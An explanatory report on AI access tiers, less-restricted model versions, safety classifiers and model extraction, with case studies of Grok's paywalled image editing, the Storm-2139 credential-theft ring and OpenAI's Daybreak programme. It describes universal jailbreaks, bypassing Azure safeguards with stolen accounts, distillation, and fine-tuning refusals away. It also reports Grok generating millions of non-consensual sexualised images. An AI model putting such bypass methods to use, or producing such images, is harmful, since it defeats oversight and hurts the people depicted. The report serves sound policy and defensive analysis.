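# How access tiers and less-restricted model versions affect misuse and model extraction

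## What access tiers, less-restricted versions and model extraction are

Companies that build large AI models rarely offer them to everyone on the same terms. One model may be available to the public through a free chat page, to businesses through a paid API, and to a few vetted security firms in a form that refuses fewer requests. An access tier is a set of conditions (payment, an identity check, an invitation, a contract) that determines which model and functions a user gets. A less-restricted version is a model, or a configuration of one, that refuses or blocks fewer requests than the generally available version. Providers make such versions largely because of dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends. Someone who asks a model to find a flaw in software may want to fix it or exploit it, and the request is often worded the same way in both cases.

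Model extraction means obtaining a model's parameters or abilities through the answers it gives, without stealing its files. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Every access tier supplies answers that a copyist could use, but tiers differ in how many answers they allow and how frank those answers are. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how whoever has the copy can study it offline and retrain it for harmful purposes, free of the original's access controls and usage limits.

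### Structured access

Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford named the theory behind these arrangements in *Structured Access* (2022), which argued that developers should let people use a model's abilities without handing over the model. He compared this to a keycard that opens some rooms of a building. He thought that publishing only part of a system works badly, because recipients either know too little to use the technology or know enough to use it for anything. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers released without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

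Shevlane's scheme has two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what purpose. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering the system, or building another like it, to escape the use controls. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page or an API (application programming interface). An API lets a customer's own software send requests to the system. He also suggested tiers for different kinds of user, and query quotas to guard against copying.

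He himself raised the obvious objection that the scheme centralises power in the companies that hold the models. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that giving everyone a tool also leaves people without a say in how others use it. Having outside bodies set the terms is still mostly a proposal. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) urge regulators to take over assigning tiers, which developers now do under their own frameworks.

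### Routes to a model

Users reach models by six main routes, and a provider's knowledge of its users varies a great deal from one to the next.

| Route | What the provider knows about the user | What it can log | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat | Often no more than an email address and a network (IP) address | Whole conversations | Yes, but a new account costs little |
| Paid subscription | The same, plus a payment method | Whole conversations | Yes |
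| Pay-per-token API | The customer and its payment method, but often not the customer's own users | Prompts, answers and safety flags, unless the customer has an exemption | Yes |
| Cloud platform | Often only what the cloud company passes on | Whatever its agreement with the cloud company allows | Yes, though it may need the cloud company's help |
| Early access | Usually a named organisation under contract | Whatever the contract allows | Yes |
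| Downloadable weights | Little or nothing | Nothing | No |

Providers sell API access by the token, which is a word or part of a word. API customers often build products for their own users, so a single account may carry traffic from thousands of people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that these customers can attach a "safety identifier" to their traffic, which lets OpenAI act against one end user without cutting off the whole application.

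A provider can still trace users who lie about their identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes tracing fraudulent accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The networks behind those accounts spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and the company now shares technical indicators with cloud providers.

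Logging is the most contested point. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and it reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers.

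Zero data retention also makes misuse harder for the provider to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems compatible with it examined each interaction separately, while some misuse is visible only across several. OpenAI's remedy, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI staff receive only a category and a severity level.

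Anthropic at first took the opposite approach, requiring business customers of two of its strongest models to accept 30 days' data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It has since moved towards OpenAI's position. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* announces a similar system that checks content in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, eligible customers in the company's vetting programme for security work who already have zero retention may keep it. Some users of a less-restricted version are therefore logged less than ordinary business customers, so preventing misuse depends more on the identity check.

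Early access means that chosen customers, partners or testers can use a model before or instead of a general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an unusual case from June 2026, when OpenAI, at the US government's request, began by giving access to a small group of trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government.

A developer that hosts a model can monitor it, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses each of these powers over a copy of the weights once someone has downloaded it.

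### Three layers of safeguard

The innermost layer is refusal, which developers train into the model. They show it examples of good refusals to imitate, or pairs of answers with the harmless one marked. This training may have only a shallow effect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites research in which most of the effect came from changes to the first few tokens of the model's response. Users have found many jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail.

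Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers and can block the main model from responding. For the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to decide whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then judges the flagged messages and blocks high-risk answers. On the two larger models in the family, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer midway. In tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, the combined system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. Instead of blocking a request, a provider can also send it to a weaker model, which is known as fallback.

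In the outermost layer, OpenAI monitors accounts over time, because weeks of attempts to chain software flaws into an attack are much stronger evidence of misuse than a single question about one flaw, which may be harmless. OpenAI may respond with extra monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or a ban. It admits that this is "a coarse tool" that also catches some defenders.

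In one of OpenAI's own tests, the outer layers stopped an attack that the model's trained refusals did not. OpenAI's automated search had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of harmful requests. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost exactly its normal score. With blocking on, the attack at first succeeded 10% of the time, and after repairs it never succeeded. That result covers only one attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with privileged access to the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more. On this evidence, the layers make misuse harder but do not rule it out.

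The layers can also affect one another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model was trained to refuse more requests when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore ask the model the same question and get different answers.

### Versions that refuse less

A "less-restricted" version of a model may have any of several safeguards loosened or removed. A trusted access programme gives vetted people or organisations such a version for approved work, usually with looser classifiers but the other safeguards intact. The programme for security work within Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity initiative, relaxes some blocks but keeps monitoring and still bars the most dangerous help. Anthropic sells the same model weights as Claude Fable for general use and as Claude Mythos, with looser classifiers, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card*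 (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Another passage of the same document describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", which cannot be right if the model still refuses.

A "helpful-only" model has had no training to refuse requests, or its developer has trained it to comply with everything. Developers keep such models for testing. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests of dangerous abilities should use a model that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released one, because otherwise a refusal can be mistaken for inability. Many developers train for refusal and other goals at the same time, so their usual process doesn't produce a helpful-only model and they have to make one separately.

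For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version and found that it was far from able to run an influence campaign on its own. The released model's refusals would have hidden this. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

Shah and colleagues recommend that a provider decide who gets the fuller version by first setting a policy on which uses justify a dual-use ability, and then asking applicants for a statement of what they intend to do, much as research institutions review risky experiments before they begin. The provider must also verify each applicant's identity, an idea taken from the "know your customer" rules that banks must follow. A developer could ask for government-issued ID, check lists of known terrorists and review the applicant's past queries.

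A provider can offer approved users a version with a dual-use ability through a separate, secured connection and give everyone else a version without it. Or it can give everyone the same model and require proof of permission only when a request involves that ability. The second design serves more people, but it depends on a detector that catches every such request. Removing the ability from all versions would be simpler, but it would make the model useless to legitimate researchers.

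### Theft, inference and distillation

A provider can lose a model in three ways. The first is theft of the weight files, either by breaking into the servers or with an insider's help. The thief then has the entire model without the provider's classifiers and account monitoring. The model may still refuse some requests, but fine-tuning, a short round of further training, easily removes those refusals. This is ordinary data theft, and providers defend against it with computer security.

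Someone may instead infer a model's weights from its outputs. The model uses its weights to calculate each answer, so an outsider can work out some of the weights from sufficiently detailed answers. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who showed that an attacker could recover approximate weights, or facts about a model's design, through its API.

The third way is distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts, stores the answers, and adjusts the student's parameters until it is likely to produce similar answers. The fullest form of distillation trains the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the chosen token alone, but outsiders usually get only text. Distillation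 doesn't require access to the teacher's weights or design. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Shevlane listed distillation among the ways to protect a model, because a smaller student conceals the structure of the original. It is a loss to the teacher's developer when an outsider does it without permission, as Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing to Claude.

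*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies parameter recovery as a form of copying a model's functions, while other surveys treat the two as separate. Separating them is more useful because inferred parameters are part of the original model, whereas a distilled student is a new model that behaves like it.

Anthropic argues that illicit copies of a model are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The company has a commercial stake, but its prediction is plausible because a copy does not learn the original's classifiers or account monitoring. Shah and colleagues suggest that the original's refusals may limit the copying of dangerous abilities in particular, because a copy cannot learn from answers the original never gave. If so, the risk depends on which version is copied, since a less-restricted version would supply answers that the general one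 withholds.

### Four questions about any access arrangement

A provider can decide who gets access by checking a payment card, a passport or an employer's contract. These prove different things, but none of them proves that the person who passed the check is the one using the account. Proxy resellers exploit this by selling access through accounts they control and hiding the real user.

What users can obtain from a model version depends on which safeguard layers it lacks, how many answers they may request, and how much detail each answer contains. A tier that is safe against misuse can still make the model easy to copy, because copying may require only a large number of harmless answers.

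A provider's rules about what clients may do are separate from its ability to see what they do. With full logs, the provider can detect patterns that no single request shows, but it also holds its clients' confidential information, which is why hospitals and banks resist full logging.

A provider can close an account within minutes or withdraw a model entirely. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 in 2026 and later restored it to a group of US organisations, according to the timeline on its product page. But no provider can recall answers it has already sent, or a student model that someone has trained on them.

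## Grok's paid image tools and the trade in stolen accounts

A payment card is the easiest of these checks to pass. It links an account to someone a bank knows, but it doesn't show the provider what that person wants the model for. Payment got a very public test as a safeguard in January 2026, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put part of its chatbot Grok behind a subscription because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs.

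### From Spicy Mode to the paywall

xAI owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users could point the account to a photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result for anyone to see. The chatbot also runs in a separate app and on a website, which do not publish the images they make.

Musk had always promoted Grok as less restricted than other chatbots. In August 2025, TechSpot reports, xAI added Spicy Mode, a setting meant for sexual content. It was a paid feature, so xAI was already using payment to decide who got a less-restricted version. Unlike applicants to a trusted access programme, subscribers did not have to justify their use of it.

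The wave of altered photographs began in late December and grew sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). From that day to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Software for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, but now anyone on X could use one free, in public, by typing a sentence.

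Conger and colleagues date the paywall to 8 January. Nolan (2026), in Fortune, dates it to 9 January, when Grok's account announced that "image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers". Users who asked for a picture got the same message and an invitation to subscribe.

The limit applied only to Grok on X, so it was narrower than the message suggested. People without a subscription could still generate images in the standalone app, according to Arab News' *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026). They could reportedly also edit images, according to Capacity's *Grok turns off AI image generator for most users* (2026).

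### Counting the images

There are four counts of the images. Bouchaud made the earliest in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics. Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes, examined a single day's output, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports her result. Conger and colleagues made the third count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the fourth, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports its figures.

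| Count | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images by Grok | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Images the Grok account posted to X | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January; people checked a selection | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
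| CCDH | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Random sample of 20,000, sorted with AI help and scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised; about 23,000 of these showed children |

The counts are fairly close. Oh's hourly rate comes to about 160,000 images a day, and the New York Times estimate comes to about 200,000.

Much of the gap between 41% and 65% comes from different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and describe their estimate as conservative. The CCDH included men and children, and counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Its estimate of three million therefore includes images made with consent, and the number made without consent is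 smaller by an unknown amount.

The figure for children rests on 101 images in the sample, which the CCDH multiplied by about 230. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true number anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age from a picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, presents this estimate as a minimum, writing of "at least" 23,000 such images.

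All four counts end before the paywall or at about the time it began, so none measures the paywall's effect. Conger and colleagues say that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but give no figure. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) mentions a "noticeable decline" in explicit deepfakes. It adds that Grok's subscriber numbers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many people paid to keep making such images. X also changed the rules again within a week, which left little time to find out.

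### Whether payment worked

A subscription might reduce abuse in two ways, the first of which is by identifying users. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* that only users who had provided full account and payment details kept the feature. According to TechSpot, the assumption is that subscribers won't misuse the feature if the company can identify them.

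A paywall can also reduce misuse by raising the cost. Many people had joined in because it was free and others were doing it, and most of them would not pay. Someone whose account X had banned would also have to pay again to come back. But a flat monthly fee does little to limit how many images each subscriber makes, because extra images within the subscription's quota cost nothing more. Charging for each image, as API providers charge for each token, would make bulk use more expensive.

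Critics replied that xAI was selling the harmful function. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky" and described it as an attempt to make money from a wave of sexual abuse imagery. On this view, a company that knows a function is causing serious harm should switch it off. If it charges instead, it earns money from every abuser who stays. Grok's reply to people it turned away, "You can subscribe to unlock these features", supported this criticism.

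Both reports describe a decline, which gives the cost argument some support. But the reports are vague, and some of the decline on X may have come from people moving to the free app, where nobody outside xAI could count the images.

The identity argument was weaker. Posting publicly under their account names had not deterred users from making the earlier requests, although many X accounts do not carry a real name. A name on file deters people only if they expect the company to act on it. An X spokesperson said that the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts. But according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A team that small could not have followed up on many users, even with good billing records.

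X soon stopped relying on payment. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on 14 January X announced new restrictions to prevent Grok from undressing real people. Nobody, including subscribers, could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing. Particle.news also reports that X blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. The critics had been right for most of a week, but their objection then lost much of its force on X because the company had stopped selling that function there.

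The new block was better aimed than the paywall because it depended on what people asked for instead of whether they had paid, but it was incomplete. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover the app or the website, where people could still make sexual content in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the app reportedly still undressed real people in images. Reuters found, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users stated that the people in them had not consented.

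### What regulators could reach

The paywall did not satisfy the authorities. In Britain, senior ministers had warned that X could face heavy fines or be blocked. On 12 January Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before making significant changes to its service, and whether it had done enough to keep such content from users and take it down. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or to have the site blocked. Ofcom welcomed the measures of 14 January but continued its investigation.

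People who switched from X to the free standalone Grok app avoided the subscription requirement and also much of Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act mainly covers material that users share with one another, search results and pornography. A chatbot that makes a picture for one person, in private and without searching the web, falls largely outside it. Ofcom said in an update of 3 February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

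Other laws covered some of what the Act missed. On 6 February it became a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, wherever the person does it. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI, covering how xAI developed and deployed Grok. India, Malaysia and the United States also began inquiries.

The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle argues that proper enforcement of this law should have helped prevent the scandal. None of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that the EU's new ban on AI "nudification"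 tools, which took effect in early December 2026, will achieve more than vigorous use of the older rules would. The Commission's investigation was still open when the ban took effect. Ofcom, which had narrowed its case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, began deciding in October whether X had broken the law.

### Storm-2139

A payment card makes a user traceable only if the user is the one who paid. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, mostly to businesses, through its cloud platform Azure. In December 2024 it sued a group that had been using accounts other people paid for. Microsoft had discovered the abuse that July, according to the security news site teiss.

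Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and describes a supply chain with three roles. Creators wrote the tools, and providers adapted them and supplied them to users, who generated the forbidden material, often sexual images of celebrities. The group accessed the AI services with legitimate customers' exposed credentials, which it had collected from public sources.

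Storm-2139's providers often sold their service in "varying tiers of service and payment", and their users may well have paid by the month like anyone else. But the users paid the providers, so Microsoft's billing records pointed to the businesses whose credentials the group had stolen. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users, but its sender was apparently trying to shift the blame onto others, so the number is only an allegation.

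Finding the people behind the accounts took Microsoft far longer than closing an account does, even with a court's help and its own investigators. It first sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia, which allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. The seizure and the court papers set members of the group against one another, and some of what they said helped to identify them. In February 2025, seven months after the discovery, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified but not named two people in the United States, and The Record reported that it was preparing criminal referrals there and abroad.

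Microsoft says that the case disrupted the group and had a powerful deterrent effect. Its evidence is that members accused each other, speculated about the lawsuit and published the lawyers' personal details. This shows that they noticed the case, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether the trade in stolen access shrank. teiss mentions evidence that the same people had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, so losing access to one provider may not have stopped them.

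### Inheriting the victim's tier

Someone who steals a credential gets the same terms of access as its owner. The owner has already passed the payment check and any identity check or contract review, so the thief doesn't have to. If the account has a large quota, the thief can use all of it. If the account has zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep the thief's prompts either. Any records it does keep are under the victim's name until someone notices a change in the pattern of use or questions the bill.

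The accounts Storm-2139 stole had Azure's safeguards in place, and Microsoft says that producing the images took deliberate efforts to bypass them. An account in a trusted access programme would spare a thief some of that work, because the provider has already loosened the classifiers for the account's owner. This makes vetted accounts more valuable to steal, so providers have to protect sign-in as carefully as they vet customers, for instance with hardware security keys, physical devices a user must have at hand to log in.

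Since then, attackers have used resold access in attacks on computer systems. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers took software built for authorised security testing, in which AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them, and ran it on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC's phrase doesn't specify whether those resellers steal accounts or open them under false names, but this hardly matters to the attacker, since either way someone else has passed the provider's checks. Developers who want to copy a model by distillation also buy from resellers.

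The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the AI tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The tools made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The NCSC named both resellers and open models as sources of the attackers' AI, without saying how many attacks relied on each. Shutting down every reseller would raise the attackers' costs, but they could still download an open model and run it themselves without an account.

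## OpenAI's Daybreak and the argument for verifying users

The trusted access programme within OpenAI's Daybreak vets users more strictly than a payment card requirement does. OpenAI asks applicants who they are and what security work they do, and gives approved applicants access to models that refuse fewer requests.

### The same request from two users

A filter that sees only the text of a dual-use request has to treat defenders and attackers alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which the user may own or may have copied from a company they plan to attack. The filter must either help the attacker or refuse the owner. A better filter would have the same problem, because the text can't establish whether the user owns the code, and an attacker can type any explanation that an owner could.

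A check on the person can use facts from outside the conversation, such as a government ID or a professional certificate, which are harder to fake than claims made in the conversation. Wybitul (2025) proposes a scheme based on such checks in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Experts in each field sort sensitive answers into categories by subject and risk, and decide which check each category requires. In the biology of pathogens, for example, basic facts might be open to everyone, gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. While the model writes an answer, a classifier identifies its category, and the system checks whether the user has the required credential. A user without it might get a refusal that names the missing credential. When the classifier is unsure, the provider can let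 the answer through with extra logging and review.

The scheme still depends on a classifier, but identifying a question's topic is easier than judging whether it is harmful. The text is enough to tell that a question is about viral proteins, but not whether it is harmful, because that depends on who is asking.

Wybitul's case is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. If a provider requires verification only for those requests, legitimate users who pass the check get an answer, and those who decline it are no worse off than before. The provider gives up little safety as long as the check keeps out nearly all attackers. The case is weaker for requests that providers now answer. An attacker can split a harmful project into questions that each look innocent, and requiring credentials for those questions would hinder everyone else who asks them as well as the attacker.

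To estimate that burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words connected with pathogens and found them in 0.85% of cases. That is not far above the roughly 0.5% of queries that one existing classifier system refuses by mistake. The average is a little misleading because a virologist would face the check almost every day, while most people never would. The conversations also came from Claude's free and cheaper paid tiers, where professional laboratory work may be rare. Wybitul proposed the scheme but did not build or test it.

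### What a check does to the numbers

To see how much verifying users can achieve, suppose that 100,000 people apply for a less-restricted version, of whom 99,900 are honest and 100 are malicious. Suppose also that the check passes 80% of the honest applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. For comparison, suppose that the provider instead gave all the applicants the same model behind a content filter, and that they all sent the same ambiguous request.

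| Illustrative safeguard | Honest users served | Malicious users served |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter, allows 80% of the requests | 79,920 | 80 |
| Strict filter, allows 5% of the requests | 4,995 | 5 |
| Check on the person | 79,920 | 5 |

Tightening the filter only moves the provider from the first row to the second. Checking the person serves as many honest users as the lenient filter and as few malicious ones as the strict filter. About one in 16,000 of the people it admits is malicious, down from one in 1,000, because the check passes 80% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones, a ratio of 16. When both groups send identical requests, a filter passes them at the same rate, so its ratio is always 1.

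The check also turns away 19,980 honest people and 95 malicious ones, or about 210 honest people for each malicious one. Anyone it rejects is almost certainly honest, which is a good reason to allow appeals. But second chances help attackers too. If each attempt were independent, a malicious applicant who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting in. In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants that its verification process did not support retries or appeals, and that its support staff could not override or explain a result. This policy prevents attackers from getting in by trying repeatedly, but it leaves honest people who are rejected by mistake with no recourse.

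These results depend on the share of applicants who are malicious. Attackers want a model that refuses less, so that share could well be higher than among ordinary customers. If it were one in 100, the same check would admit 50 malicious people instead of five. The number of malicious people admitted also doesn't measure harm, since one person with a capable model can attack many targets. And the check screens only applicants, so it doesn't prevent account theft. If thieves took over one in 10,000 of the honest users' approved accounts, they would hold eight, more than the five that malicious applicants obtained by fooling the check.

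### How Trusted Access became Daybreak

OpenAI started the programme on 5 February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four models it made for security work that year. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Some of its partners had found that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions. OpenAI added tiers in which stronger verification unlocked more powerful functions, with the new model at the top. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview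 model to only about 40 organisations.

The early participants were mostly large organizations. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

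OpenAI first released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber designed mainly to refuse less, and then on 22 June released a full version that was also better at security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the full version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 25.95% for the general model GPT-5.5. On two other security benchmarks, it led GPT-5.5 by between four and seven percentage points. The programme then had three access levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, approved defenders could use it with looser safeguards, and a smaller group with further approval could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

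On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the two approved levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gave defenders OpenAI's general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen security requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red gave access to specialised models, starting with the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised work that imitates an attacker's, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). Approval under the older scheme did not carry over to Red.

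### Removing filters and retraining the model

Alongside the new tiers, OpenAI published a test of how often its models complete requests about advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several flaws together, getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
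| GPT-5.5-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the outer filters but leaves Sol itself unchanged. On this test, that unblocked one request in 200, and Sol itself refused nearly all the others. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on Sol, with further training partly to reduce refusals, and it completed 95% of the requests. For requests like these, then, a provider that wants to serve penetration testers has to change the model, because removing the filters has almost no effect.

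Retraining a model to refuse less also gives the provider a second model to test and protect separately, because refusals are part of the model's weights. A filter is a setting that the provider can switch off for one customer and back on the next day. Anyone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber would get a model that already complies with most such requests, whereas someone who stole Sol's weights would first have to train the refusals away.

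The outer filters may still matter. OpenAI chose advanced requests for this test, the kind that Sol's own training makes it most likely to refuse. With ordinary defensive work, such as examining a suspicious file, the model may be willing to help and the filter may be the only obstacle. OpenAI says its filters do block legitimate work of this kind. But the test contains no ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps the defenders OpenAI recommends it for.

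The test also doesn't measure whether a Red model still refuses the requests it should. A score of 95% would be good if the requests came from authorised testers, but if the model would complete just as many of them for anyone, the score would show that it had stopped distinguishing legitimate requests from illegitimate ones. One of OpenAI's published examples asks for a tool to bypass the protection of stored credentials on a Mac, without indicating who is asking or why. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The model can't distinguish a tester from a thief based on a request like that, so the account check has to provide all the protection.

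A model can also complete a request without answering it correctly. OpenAI set the requests itself and did not disclose in its announcement how many there were. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* repeats the percentages without any independent check. The article does support the complaint behind the test, reporting that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

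### Willingness and skill

A model that refuses less is not necessarily more skilled, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did no better than Sol on two of the benchmarks in the August announcement. In one, an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) looks for flaws in a body of code and writes them up. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6-Cyber's lower score on this benchmark to shorter and less detailed reports. In the other, ExploitBench, an agent tries to develop a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full attack. Sol performed best under the standard limit of 300 turns and used fewer tokens, but doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

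GPT-5.6-Cyber did beat Sol on ExploitGym, which is easier than ExploitBench because more of the target's defences are switched off. It also did better on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8 that could be combined, and Google fixed the reported vulnerability. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, told OpenAI that the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. Such testimonials come from partners OpenAI selected, though the V8 flaw has a public record.

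The specialised training therefore helped with certain tasks, but most of the skill was already in Sol, which anyone can use with its safeguards on. An attacker who found a jailbreak for Sol would have much of what Red offers without applying for access, so verifying Red applicants adds to Sol's safeguards but can't replace them.

### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

The case for checking users became more pressing with OpenAI's next model, Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level in its policy for rating dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of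 attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed the release and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

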